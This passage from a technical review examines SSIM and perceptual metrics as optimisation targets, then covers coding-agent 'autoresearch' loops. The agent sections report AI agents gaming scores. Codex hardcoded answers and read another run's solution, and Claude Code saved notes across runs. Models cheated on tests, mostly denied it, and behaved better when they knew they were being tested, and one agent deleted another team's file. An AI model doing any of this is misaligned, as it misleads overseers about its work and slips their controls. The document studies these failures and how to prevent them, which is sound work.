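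MS-SSIM and MAE took the top two places at denoising. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the task, because a denoising network has to separate detail from noise, and the smooth output that these metrics favour removes the noise. Blurring, shrinking or compression has already destroyed some of the detail in the other three tasks, so a network has to estimate it. MS-SSIM favours something close to the average of all the possible estimates. In the team's examples, MS-SSIM and MAE produced blurry images on deblurring and super-resolution. On denoising, LPIPS and DISTS sometimes left noise that resembled texture in smooth areas.

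The other metrics left their own kinds of damage:

- VSI, GMSD and the related metric FSIM rely heavily on the strength of local edges. Networks trained on them produced ringing, which is a pattern of false edges running alongside the real ones.
- GMSD also averages in an unusual way. It measures how much the error varies across the image, so an image that is equally bad everywhere gets a perfect score.
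- VIF, a metric based on information theory, led to exaggerated contrast.
- CW-SSIM covered compressed images with repeating patterns, which supports the warning from Dohmen and colleagues that its tolerance for small shifts may permit unnatural results.

The study also compared each metric's ranking of the 11 networks with people's ranking. For MS-SSIM the rank correlation was 0.56 on denoising but only 0.13 on deblurring. For LPIPS it was between 0.71 and 0.86 on all four tasks. A team that trained several deblurring networks and kept the one with the best MS-SSIM would therefore have been little more likely to get the one people preferred than if it had chosen at random. The comparison somewhat favours LPIPS, because the network trained on LPIPS naturally scored best on it, and people happened to like that network too.

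These results come from one network design per task and a small group of young participants. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the particular artefacts may depend on the starting point, the network and the optimiser.

### When people preferred the SSIM-trained images

An earlier experiment strongly favoured SSIM. In *Learning to Generate Images With Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Snell, Ridgeway and colleagues (2015) trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and then rebuild it, on greyscale pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. The code contained 256 binary values. They trained one network on SSIM and an otherwise identical one on mean squared error. Twenty people each compared the two outputs for 100 pictures, with the original shown between them. They chose the SSIM version for 86.25% of the pictures, and even the participant who liked it least chose it 63% of the time.

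The team repeated the test with pictures of 96 × 96 pixels and added MAE to the comparison. People ranked the output of the MS-SSIM network first in 709 of 1,000 cases. With a variational autoencoder, a type of network that can also generate new pictures, they ranked the MS-SSIM version first in 992 of 1,000. The networks trained with MS-SSIM kept fine details, such as the faces of monkeys and cats, that those trained with the other losses blurred.

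There was also some evidence that training with MS-SSIM improved performance on other tasks. Snell and colleagues trained autoencoders on photographs of 38 people's faces under varied lighting, then used the codes to identify the person. The error rate was 3.5% with MS-SSIM and 5.6% with either of the other losses. The MS-SSIM codes also gave better estimates of where the light was coming from.

These preferences are too large to be due to chance, and they contradict any general claim that training on SSIM cannot improve images. Several differences between the studies may explain why Ding and colleagues found no such advantage. Snell and colleagues gave every scale in MS-SSIM an exponent of 1, so the finest scale counted as much as the others, whereas the standard version gives it very little weight. They also trained their networks on SSIM or MS-SSIM from the beginning, rather than starting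 with MAE and switching.

The most important difference is probably the quality of the competing images. The pictures were small, greyscale and heavily compressed, and the only alternatives were pixel losses, which blurred them badly. Nobody compared the SSIM outputs with those from a loss like LPIPS, which did not yet exist. Snell and colleagues reported no human judgements for super-resolution, which is a harder test of how well a network invents detail. Training on MS-SSIM for that task raised SSIM from 0.751 to 0.761 on one set of test photographs and lowered PSNR slightly, which shows only that the training improved the kind of score it was optimising.

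### The perception-distortion trade-off

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved a result that helps to reconcile the two experiments. Beyond a certain point, a restoration method cannot match its references more closely without its outputs becoming easier to tell from real images. This holds for every full-reference metric, including SSIM.

The proof depends on keeping two quantities apart. Distortion is the average difference between an output and its own reference, for example 1 − SSIM. Perceptual quality, in their sense, involves no reference at all. Imagine showing an ideal observer either a real image or an output, each half of the time, and asking which it is. The observer's chance of being right is:

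½ + ½ × (total variation distance between real images and outputs)

The total variation distance measures how much two probability distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If the outputs have the same distribution as real images, the distance is 0 and an observer can only guess whether a given image is real. A method that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would therefore have perfect perceptual quality but very high distortion.

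Let P(D) be the smallest distance from real images that any method can achieve while keeping its average distortion at or below D. P(D) can never increase as D grows, because every method that satisfies a strict limit also satisfies a looser one.

The best possible curve also lies on or below the straight line between any two of its points. This is because two methods, one with low distortion and one with realistic outputs, can be mixed by tossing a coin for each image to decide which to use. The mixture's distortion is the average of the two methods' distortions, and its total variation distance from real images is at most the average of their distances. A curve with this shape is steepest at the low-distortion end, where the last small improvements in the score require the largest losses of realism.

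Blau and Michaeli prove in another theorem that, in general, no method achieves both the best score and perfect realism, so the curve is not flat. Suppose that several different images could have produced the same blurry input. To match the statistics of real images for any mix of inputs, a method must return each of these images as often as it is the true one. But to get the best average score, it must return an answer with the best expected score for that input. If there is only one such answer, the method returns it every time, and the other possibilities never appear. The distributions might still match by coincidence for one particular mix of images, but an arbitrarily small change to the mix can break the match.

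For example, if a pixel value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the added noise also has a variance of 1, multiplying the noisy value by 0.5 gives the lowest possible mean squared error, 0.5. However, the outputs then have only half the variance of the original values. Multiplying by 0.71 instead restores the full variance but raises the error to 0.59.

Averaging is only one way to lose realism. Blau and Michaeli also removed noise from a set of images, some of handwritten digits and some blank, with a rule that always returned the single most probable original. The rule never blurred anything, but as the noise increased it returned more and more blank images, because a blank was more probable than any single digit image.

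Perfect realism requires at most twice the minimum mean squared error. A method that picks at random from the possible originals, according to their probabilities, has perfect perceptual quality and exactly twice the minimum error, a loss of 3 decibels in PSNR. In the patch of hair, for example, adding invented texture raises the squared error from 50 to 100. The proof does not establish such a limit for SSIM, and the trade-off can be milder or harsher depending on the metric.

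Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 existing super-resolution methods by distortion and by NIQE, an automatic measure of how natural an image looks. They made separate plots for SSIM, MS-SSIM and four other distortion measures. In every plot, the region of very low distortion and very natural images was empty. Near that region, methods with lower distortion produced less natural images, though farther away lower distortion could go together with better images. SRGAN, which people had rated as excellent in an earlier study, did poorly on all the distortion measures.

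This fits the human experiments. The tiny autoencoder images were poor enough that a better loss improved both the score and their appearance, whereas the sharper images in the deblurring and super-resolution tests were nearer the limit. It also means that SSIM can be useful early in a project and misleading later, and that the score alone does not show when this happens.

According to *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), the theorem implies that even a better similarity metric will cause artefacts on some data unless the compressed file allows perfect reconstruction. The paper treats this as a strong counterargument to the hope, shared by some developers, that such a metric will remove the problem. More recent theory adds file size as a third quantity. In the version described by *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), the aim is the lowest distortion for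 a given file size and level of realism.

Realism, as the theorem defines it, is a property of a whole collection of images. It may differ from what people like, and it is different from usefulness. Blau and Michaeli name medical imaging as a field where low distortion may matter more than realism. A low SSIM is not evidence of realism, because many methods do poorly on both.

### LPIPS, DISTS and the asymmetry between assessing and training

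LPIPS and DISTS did well in the human comparison because of how they handle texture. Both pass the output and the reference through VGG, a network trained to recognise objects, and compare the resulting feature maps. A feature map records how strongly a pattern, such as a diagonal line, appears at each position. LPIPS measures the distance between the maps position by position, with weights fitted to human judgements.

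DISTS applies two formulas much like SSIM's to each pair of maps. One compares the maps' averages over the whole image, and the other uses their covariance. The averages hardly change if one patch of grass replaces another, so a network trained on DISTS can generate grass that was not in the original without lowering its score much. The result may still look right, which makes DISTS a risky loss where hallucinations are dangerous.

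Both metrics remain popular for training. *Feature-Guided Diffusion for Non-Differentiable Inverse Rendering* (2026), which recovers the settings of a 3D scene from a picture, found that LPIPS was generally a better objective than squared error in its five test cases. *MILO* (2025) presents a smaller metric intended for assessment and training, and reports good results in image restoration and generation.

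*The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a metric that predicts human ratings more accurately is also a better loss. The researchers compared six metrics that shared the DISTS formula but took their features from different networks, including an untrained VGG network with random weights. They measured how well each metric agreed with human ratings on four collections, then used each metric as the loss to train SwinIR, a super-resolution network that had already trained on pixel errors.

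They also tried adding an adversarial loss, which requires a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish outputs from real images, while the main network learns to produce outputs that the discriminator classifies as real. Blau and Michaeli had shown that such a loss pushes the outputs towards the statistics of real images, and that changing its weight adjusts the trade-off between distortion and realism.

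| Source of features | Agreement with ratings | Quality after training on the metric alone | Quality with adversarial loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.85 | 59.4 | 61.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.81 | 54.4 | 62.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.77 | 56.5 | 61.6 |
| Swin-T | 0.75 | 57.9 | 61.9 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.70 | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.64 | 58.0 | 55.7 |

The quality columns average four automatic no-reference scores on a scale from 1 to 100. Training on pixel errors alone gave 52.0, and the real photographs scored 64.4. The random network agreed least with human ratings on average, but as a training loss it ranked second of the six, 3.6 points above ResNet-50. This is probably because even random filters respond to edges and textures at particular positions, and so preserve much of the information the loss depends on.

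With the adversarial loss, the five metrics based on trained networks gave almost the same results, and only the one based on a random network fell behind. The metric therefore still had to be reasonably accurate, but further accuracy did not visibly improve these scores. The choice of discriminator mattered about as much as the choice of trained metric. In the version that also kept the pixel loss, the average ranged from 62.1 to 63.9 across discriminators and from 60.8 to 62.5 across trained metrics. Conversely, discriminators that had helped in training were a poor starting point for building new quality metrics.

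The main weakness of the study is that no people judged the trained outputs. The four automatic scores sometimes contradicted each other. When Zhang and colleagues trained on CLIP-ViT features together with pixel errors, one score ranked the result first of the six and two ranked it last. These scores may miss the same unfamiliar artefacts that make full-reference metrics unreliable. Six metrics and a single super-resolution network are also too few to establish a general rule. The study still gives good reason to doubt that success on rating collections carries over to training. Ding and colleagues had found the same with human judges.

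### Designing an objective around a metric's mistakes

*HoOPOE* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried to build an objective for holographic displays that resists this kind of failure. These displays use laser light to create images with real depth, but the light waves interfere and cover the picture with grainy speckle. Software can reduce the speckle by using gradient descent to adjust the millions of pixels in the display's pattern. The first objective *HoOPOE* tried was CVVDP, a detailed model of human vision that predicts how visible the differences between two videos are.

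The optimiser found images that looked bad but scored highly on CVVDP. In one example, the image optimised on CVVDP scored more than one unit higher than a visibly better one. A one-unit difference is supposed to mean that 75% of people would prefer the higher-scoring image. Chen and colleagues considered whether the optimiser had got stuck, which is common with complicated metrics. But different starting points led to similarly good scores, so they concluded that the optimisation had succeeded and the metric was scoring the results too highly.

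The replacement, HoOPOE, is deliberately simple. It separates each image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, splits each channel into four levels of detail, and calculates a squared error using 12 weights. Three more weights control how much the loss penalises flicker at different speeds.

A search program chose the 12 weights. It proposed a set, ran a complete hologram optimisation with it, and scored the finished images with CVVDP, repeating this 1,300 times on five photographs. The weights therefore reflected the artefacts that hologram optimisation produces. People chose the other three weights in a knockout tournament between 50 candidates.

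In the main user study, 12 people made 4,362 forced-choice comparisons on five new scenes, and the analysis excluded one participant as an outlier. Participants preferred HoOPOE to the next best loss 68% of the time on average. Part of this advantage came from optimising eight video frames together, whereas the competing losses handled each frame separately. HoOPOE still did best in another study, which used single frames and had 18 participants. In the main study, participants viewed simulated holograms on an ordinary monitor, so the faults of any particular holographic display did not affect the comparison. Chen and colleagues also tested the losses on a real holographic display, where HoOPOE again did best, judging by camera captures of the output.

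The result gives little direct evidence about SSIM. Chen and colleagues tried SSIM, MS-SSIM and MILO as losses, but left them out of the user study because other losses had looked better in their own trials. They cite a 2022 benchmark by Yang and colleagues in which people preferred holograms optimised on MS-SSIM to those optimised on 11 other metrics. That benchmark used single-colour images, so it could not reveal errors in colour or flicker.

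More realistic models of vision did not help either, and the holograms got worse when the team added effects such as visual masking, in which busy areas hide errors. CVVDP includes many such effects. It failed as a target for optimising millions of pixels but was good enough for choosing 12 weights. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of values the optimiser could change, since a search over 12 numbers has far fewer ways to reach an image that the metric scores wrongly.

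## An agent that edits a pipeline until the score rises

A coding agent has many more ways to exploit a metric's mistakes than the search that chose HoOPOE's 12 weights. It is a language model that can read files, write programs and run them, so it can change the network, the loss or the way the pipeline prepares its images. Developers can leave it to edit a pipeline unattended overnight, and it keeps whatever changes raise the score.

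### The autoresearch loop

In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised this method under the name autoresearch. Karpathy's agent improved a short program for training a language model. For an image pipeline tuned on SSIM, one round of the loop would look like this:

1. The agent reads the current code and the log of earlier attempts.
2. It makes one change, such as a different loss, and saves the new version so that it can undo the change later.
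3. It trains the network for a fixed time, often 5 to 20 minutes.
4. A scoring program that the agent may not edit compares the outputs with the reference images and prints the average SSIM.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version.
6. It writes the result in the log and starts the next round.

Nobody has to look at an image. Some loops add gates, which are further tests that a change must pass. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026) applies the method to simulations of atoms and keeps a change only if it improves the score and passes every gate. The loop also discards any attempt labelled as cheating in its log.

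There seems to be no published experiment in which an agent repeatedly edited a pipeline to raise its SSIM score and people then judged the images. The claim that an agent would game SSIM is therefore an inference from how SSIM behaves under other optimisers and how agents behave with other scores.

The closest image case is a loop for CT reconstruction, which turns X-ray measurements into a picture. Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, had an agent implement 26 established methods and tune each one for 20 rounds. The agent optimised a score they call headroom:

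headroom = 1 − (error of the output) / (error of the standard reconstruction)

The error is the square root of the mean squared error. A method that does no better than the standard reconstruction gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. Maier and colleagues also reported SSIM as a secondary check, but the agent never optimised it. Their results on real low-dose scans show how the choice of score would have changed the ranking:

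| Method | Headroom | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| ITNet (trained network) | 0.376 | 0.979 |
| Variational network (trained) | 0.159 | 0.952 |
| Total variation (no training) | 0.096 | 0.964 |
| PWLS-TV (no training) | 0.062 | 0.965 |

Both untrained methods penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which smooths the image. They removed less of the error than the variational network but had a higher SSIM, so a loop that kept the method with the highest SSIM would have selected them over the network. Several other methods had a headroom of 0 and still reached an SSIM of 0.82 or more. The comparison covers only five test patients, and headroom is a proxy that favours smooth images, so the comparison does not show which method would be most useful to a radiologist.

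### Five ways to raise an image score

An agent optimising SSIM could raise the score in at least five ways. Only some of these gains would remain if the same program scored images from new patients.

| Route | Possible change to the code | Gain on new patients | Better images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Aligning the MRI and CT scans properly before training | Yes | Yes |
| Smoothing | Averaging neighbouring pixels before saving the output | Yes | Usually not |
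| Changed preprocessing or settings | Doubling the data range | Yes | No |
| Selection on noise | A harmless change that happened to get a lucky score | No | No |
| Memorised answers | Storing corrections for particular validation scans | No | No |

Some improvements are real. In an extra search of 40 rounds, Maier and colleagues' agent combined parts of existing methods into a network with 969 adjustable values. The network reached a headroom of 0.324, not far below that of ITNet, which has about 233,000 adjustable values. The agent worked alone for the first 20 rounds, and a person suggested untried directions for the other 20. The agent invented no new method, according to the paper, but a network this small could still be useful.

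A real improvement may also depend on conditions particular to the loop's data. Maier and colleagues ran a second task on simulated breast scans without any noise. The best method, a network that cleans up a finished reconstruction, had a headroom of 0.89. When the team added mild noise to the test measurements, its headroom fell to 0.00, while another method's rose from 0.72 to 0.93, the highest of all. Retraining on noisy data restored much of the original order. A hospital with noisier scans would have chosen the wrong network if it had relied on the noise-free ranking, even though the agent had not cheated.

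#### Smoothing

An agent can blur an image with one line of code, and it can unintentionally exploit the score this way. It may add a filter to remove noise, and if the score rises, the loop requires it to keep the filter. Later changes then build on a pipeline that blurs its images.

*Autoresearch for LWIR Super-Resolution* anticipates this problem. It is a plan for enlarging images from heat-sensing cameras and reports no results of its own. The agent would train each version for 10 minutes, completing about 44 a night, and keep those that raise PSNR. The program would also record SSIM, because a rise in PSNR with a fall in SSIM may indicate a "blurring trick". A person should then investigate, but the loop would not reject the change automatically.

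This check would probably miss most blurring. In the patch of hair described earlier, a smooth guess scores better than invented texture on both PSNR and SSIM, so nobody would see a reason to investigate. The plan includes a sharpness measure in the full evaluation of finished models, which would be a better warning if the program also recorded it during the search.

The plan's other safeguards deal with different problems. The agent cannot edit the scoring file, its model has to beat ordinary interpolation, and the program limits output pixels to between 0 and 1. Validation images come from different scenes than the training images. The random seed is fixed for evaluation but not for training, so scores would still vary by chance.

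Combining several scores may seem safer than using one. Zhang and colleagues, whose agents designed programs for a logic problem, combined 42 scores written by language models. They based each score's weight on its median rank correlation with the others, and gave older scores less weight. A score that correlated weakly with most of the others therefore had little effect on the combined score.

For images, that rule could strengthen the preference for blur. Suppose a team combines SSIM, MS-SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS, and the first three have rank correlations of 0.8 with one another and 0.1 with LPIPS. Each of the first three then has a median correlation of 0.8, and LPIPS has 0.1. LPIPS would get 0.1 / 2.5, or 4%, of the total weight, although it may be the only score that penalises the blur properly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule cannot distinguish an informative majority from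 a group of redundant scores. They added another agent that reviews the scores and can change their weights.

#### Changed preprocessing and settings

The usual protection is to let the agent edit only the pipeline and keep the scoring program read-only. This prevents the agent from doubling the data range directly. However, some scoring programs work out the range from the output image, as torchmetrics does, and others use a normalisation function from the pipeline's own code. In both cases, editing the pipeline can still change how the score is calculated.

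Score designers can also create such openings. In *Agentic MR method development and MR autoresearch*, Zaiss, Weinmüller and colleagues (2026) let agents edit both the instructions for an MRI scan and the code that reconstructs the picture. A simulator produced each scan, and a program ranked the attempts by their average pixel difference from an ideal image. Before comparing the images, the program scaled each to the same average brightness, because simulated brightness can vary with resolution. Zaiss and colleagues note that the score therefore does not enforce signal strength. An agent could weaken the signal without worsening its score, even though a weaker signal would make a real scan noisier.

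The rules disqualified attempts that overfitted to the ideal image, took more than 10 seconds to scan or took more than two minutes to reconstruct. Another loophole appeared when the team moved to a real scanner. The target was now a scan that took about 86 seconds, and an agent could match it almost perfectly by repeating the same scan. The team therefore changed the score to:

loss = 1 − (share of the baseline error removed) × (share of the scan time saved)

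An exact copy that takes 86 seconds saves no time and gets a loss of 1, the same as a fast scan that removes none of the error. A 43-second scan that removes 80% of the error gets 0.60, which is better than the 0.70 for a perfect match in 60 seconds. The formula closes the loophole, but it also sets how much accuracy a shorter scan is worth, and a doctor might choose a different balance. Zaiss and colleagues, who tested one healthy volunteer, report that agents cut the scan time by more than half with acceptable quality.

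### Selection on noise

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that make no difference to the images. The scores will still vary, because training begins with random weights and presents the examples in random order. If these random errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.002 SSIM, the largest of the 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. The best-scoring change will therefore appear to be about 0.005 SSIM better than the original.

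That is as large as the spread in MS-SSIM among the top four entries in SynthRAD2025's MRI track. The expected false gain is 0.003 after 10 attempts and 0.0065 after 1,000, so most of it comes early.

If the original version's score contains the same kind of error, the first change has a 1 in 2 chance of setting a new record, the second has a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. Over 100 rounds, the loop would keep about four worthless changes on average. In the log, they would look like steady progress, and the agent may have written a sensible reason for each.

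Most searches also include some changes that help. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.001, half that of the noise. The best of 100 changes will appear about 0.0056 better. True effects account for a fifth of the total variance, so on average only a fifth of that gain, or 0.0011, is real.

A loop can require a minimum gain before it keeps a change. In *Optimizing the Optimizer* (2026), an agent speeds up calculations of molecular shapes, and a change must bring the value being minimised below the previous best by a set margin. In the example of 100 worthless changes, a margin of 0.0066 over an accurately measured baseline would keep the chance of accepting any of them at 5%. But it would also reject nearly all changes with a true gain of 0.001.

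Retraining only the winner, with a new random seed, takes less computation. If the gain was luck, the expected gain in the repeat is zero. This check works when the error comes from training. But some of the error may come from the choice of validation scans, which may suit one version of the network by chance. A repeat on the same scans would reproduce that error, so the team would need scans from new patients.

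The outcome of a whole search also varies between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the same search twice with the same expert-written score. One run found a program that could solve problems with 2,560 variables, and the other stopped at 640. A team that compares two image scores by running the loop once with each could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the scores.

### Memorised answers

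Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, found an agent memorising answers in a text task. They needed a program that reads an imperfect transcript of someone reciting the Quran, identifies the verses, and divides the transcript between them. The program must also reject recordings that contain no recitation. The score is the sum of the errors on these three parts, so lower is better, and a program that rejects everything scores 2.0.

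Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, made three runs each. Every run began with the same nearly empty file and lasted at most 30 experiments or one hour. In the first study, the agents tuned their programs on the same 258 recordings that determined the score. When a program made a mistake, the failure report included the correct verse numbers.

Codex and Claude Code found the same general method, but Codex reached an average score of 0.0071 and Claude Code reached 0.0783, where lower is better. By experiment 13, all three Claude Code runs had stopped and Codex was only moderately ahead, with scores of 0.026 to 0.044. Codex made most of its remaining gains by adding special cases. Its final programs contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. One Codex program checked for a particular garbled transcript and returned the right verse, which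 could help only with that recording.

Two Codex runs scored better than the answer key, which scored about 0.008 because two recordings had inconsistent labels. A score better than the answer key's is a useful warning sign, though in most tasks the answer key's score is harder to calculate. The instructions did not prohibit hardcoding, and the agent had followed the loop's rules.

For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues made four changes:

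- They kept 107 recordings for a held-out test and let the agents tune on the other 151.
- They removed the correct answers from the failure reports.
- They told both agents about the held-out test and that memorising would not help with it.
- They ran each agent in a fresh copy of the project, without access to other runs.

The hardcoded verse numbers disappeared. The table shows the averages over three runs, and lower scores are better.

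| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, visible recordings | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| Second study, tuning recordings | 0.069 | 0.020 |
| Second study, held-out recordings | 0.121 | 0.251 |
| Held-out recordings, without the rejection error | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Codex's programs transferred better at identifying and dividing verses, contrary to what the team had expected from the first study. Its full held-out score was worse because one run failed to reject a recording without recitation. The held-out set contained only two such recordings, so this single mistake added 0.5 to that run's score. Three runs per agent are too few to draw strong conclusions about the agents in general from either difference. The count of hardcoded answers is stronger evidence because it separated the two agents in every run of the first study.

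The experiment cannot show which of the four changes stopped the memorising, because the team made them all at once. Removing the correct answers from the failure reports left the agents less to copy, the warning gave them a reason not to copy, and the isolation cut them off from other runs. A held-out test can affect an agent that does not know about it only by leaving fewer recordings for tuning. The paper concludes that memorising vanished "with one paragraph of disclosure", but its own discussion of the design rules out such a specific explanation. Testing every combination of the four changes would take 16 versions of the experiment, or 96 runs if each of two agents ran three times per version. Askarbekuly and colleagues suggest varying only the disclosure next.

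The team had isolated the runs after finding leaks. One Codex run used the project's shared version history to read a Claude Code run's unfinished solution. Claude Code twice saved notes for future runs in its permanent memory. The team discarded and repeated the contaminated runs of the second study. An agent editing an image pipeline would gain most from finding the reference images. A read-only scoring file does not protect those images if they are on a disk the agent can read, so scoring should run on a separate machine, as it does in *Optimizing the Optimizer*.

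The second study also produced a useful program. It scored 0.079 on the held-out recordings, against 0.760 for the company's existing software, and has since replaced that software. Askarbekuly and colleagues describe this as a tenfold improvement, but 0.5 of the old software's score came from one missed rejection. Without that error, the old software would have scored about 0.26. The team also chose the new program by its held-out results, which makes its score look slightly better than it should, and nobody had tuned the old software for this score.

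### A loop whose results people judged

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compared a loop's score with human preferences, also on a text task. Prolific sells human evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in finding that automated loops need people. It has published the annotation data, so others can check the results.

An agent tried to improve the training of a small language model on pairs of answers, each with a label for the better one. The score was the share of other pairs on which the trained model's choice matched the label. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition. Prolific describes the scoring pairs as held out, but the agent used them to decide which changes to keep.

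The loop made 50 attempts in about eight hours, and 45 of them ran. Attempt 18 scored 0.508, the only result above 0.500. The agent later tried to recover that result and got 0.454. The loop accepted changes after a single run, which could not show whether the 0.508 was luck. Later attempts built on attempt 18, and the agent settled on a recipe that scored 0.492.

A researcher then gave the same model the results and asked for an approach the loop had not tried. It suggested training a small add-on instead of the whole model and using only pairs with a clear difference in quality. This raised the score to 0.628, and a larger add-on raised it to 0.648. Participants recruited through Prolific, 305 in total, made 1,507 comparisons between answers from the five models without knowing which model had written each one.

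| Model | Score | Wins against the untrained model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: starting recipe | 0.464 | 52.7% | 44–61% |
| B: the loop's final choice | 0.492 | 52.1% | 43–61% |
| C: small add-on, filtered data | 0.628 | 66.4% | 58–74% |
| D: larger add-on, filtered data | 0.648 | 59.7% | 51–68% |

According to the score, recipes A and B made the model worse than no training. People rated them about level with the untrained model, but the intervals are wide enough to include a small loss or a moderate gain, so the disagreement over these two recipes is weak. The score and the ratings may also differ simply because they come from different training runs. Prolific retrained every recipe for about an hour on the full data before showing its answers to people, whereas the scores match those of the earlier, shorter runs.

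The large improvement from B to C appeared in both the score and the participants' judgments. D then scored higher than C, but C came first in the overall human ranking. Prolific's *When does an AI metric agree with humans?* describes this as people reversing a small gain in the score. But when people compared C and D directly, D won 52.1% of the time, with an interval from 43% to 61%, so the study cannot show that D was worse. Prolific also reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between the score and the human ranking of the four trained models, but a random order of four models would do at least that well one time in six.

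The individual answers show more clearly what the score missed. Asked for a haiku about autumn, model D kept adding verses and repeating the same lines. All three people who compared its answer with model B's short poem preferred the short poem. The labels came from GPT-4, an earlier language model that tends to favour long, heavily structured answers, so training on those labels could raise the score by making answers longer. People chose the lower-scoring model's answer in 24 of 40 decided cases about emotional tone, but in only 21 of 72 about personal advice.

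An SSIM loop could fail in a similar way, with blur instead of length. A large rise from a very poor starting point would probably be visible to people, as it was in the autoencoder experiments of Snell and colleagues. A rise of 0.005 late in the search might come from noise, extra smoothing or a small real improvement, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. To detect such a small difference, a study would need far more comparisons per pair of models than Prolific collected.

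### How often current agents cheat

In early December 2026, several news outlets reported that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. Gray Swan measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and has tested 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

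| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

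These headline results compare developers and do not show that each developer's newer models cheat less than its older ones. Google's Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they belong to different product lines, so age may not explain the gap. Gray Swan's definition also covers more than gaming a score. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

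How often an agent takes a shortcut depends heavily on the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt agents into a shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. These results suggest progress between the two versions, but also that an agent may behave better in a recognisable test than in a hospital's image pipeline. The comparison covers one environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

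Cybersecurity tests from July 2026 found much more cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, so an agent's own account of a rising score is poor evidence. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of the runs that had passed. Explicit prohibitions and warnings reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more under some of these instructions.

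Removing shortcuts may work better than forbidding agents to use them. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the function that evaluates the work. Simple changes to the environment reduced the rate of shortcut use by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 87.7%), which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as many tasks as before. But models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Raising an image pipeline's score also becomes harder once the easy improvements have run out.

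Reviewing the code and the agent's logs helps to catch what remains. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification in the agent's written reasoning. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming tasks in which agents could easily hardcode the test answers. A language model that reviewed the solutions detected clear cases very well, and held-out tests added little. A reviewer could find a stored reference image or an edited normalisation step in the same way. An added smoothing filter would be harder to judge because many legitimate pipelines contain one, and the code for a network that has learned to blur may contain no suspicious lines.

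## Image translation: similarity scores against clinical use

Using a network's images for their intended purpose can reveal that it has learned to blur, which a code review may miss. Synthetic CTs are used to calculate radiation dose. Two public contests measured the dose alongside image similarity, and later work on the same data examined how reliable the reference images are.

### From a scan to a radiation dose

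In paired translation, a network trains on pairs of scans from the same patient and learns to produce one from the other, such as a CT from an MRI. CT values are in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which air is −1000 and water is 0. Radiotherapy dose calculations depend on these values because bone, muscle and lung weaken a beam by different amounts.

Hospitals want synthetic CTs for two main reasons. A synthetic CT made from an MRI would let doctors plan treatment without giving the patient a second scan. Synthetic CTs could also help doctors adapt the treatment as the patient's body changes over several weeks. For this second use, the input is usually a cone-beam CT, the lower-quality scan that a treatment machine takes to position the patient.

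SynthRAD2025 had one track for each use. Rogowski and colleagues gathered paired scans of 2,362 patients from five European university hospitals, 1,472 of them with cone-beam CT. The scans showed the head and neck, chest or abdomen. The organisers ranked the entries on 11 measures of three kinds:

- Image similarity: MS-SSIM, PSNR and the mean absolute error in HU.
- Segmentation: a program called TotalSegmentator outlined organs in the real and synthetic CTs. One measure was the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes, so that 1 means perfect overlap. The other was the distance between the outlines.
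- Dose: for photons and protons separately, the pass rate, the average dose error around the tumour, and the error in dose-volume summaries, such as the average dose to nearby organs.

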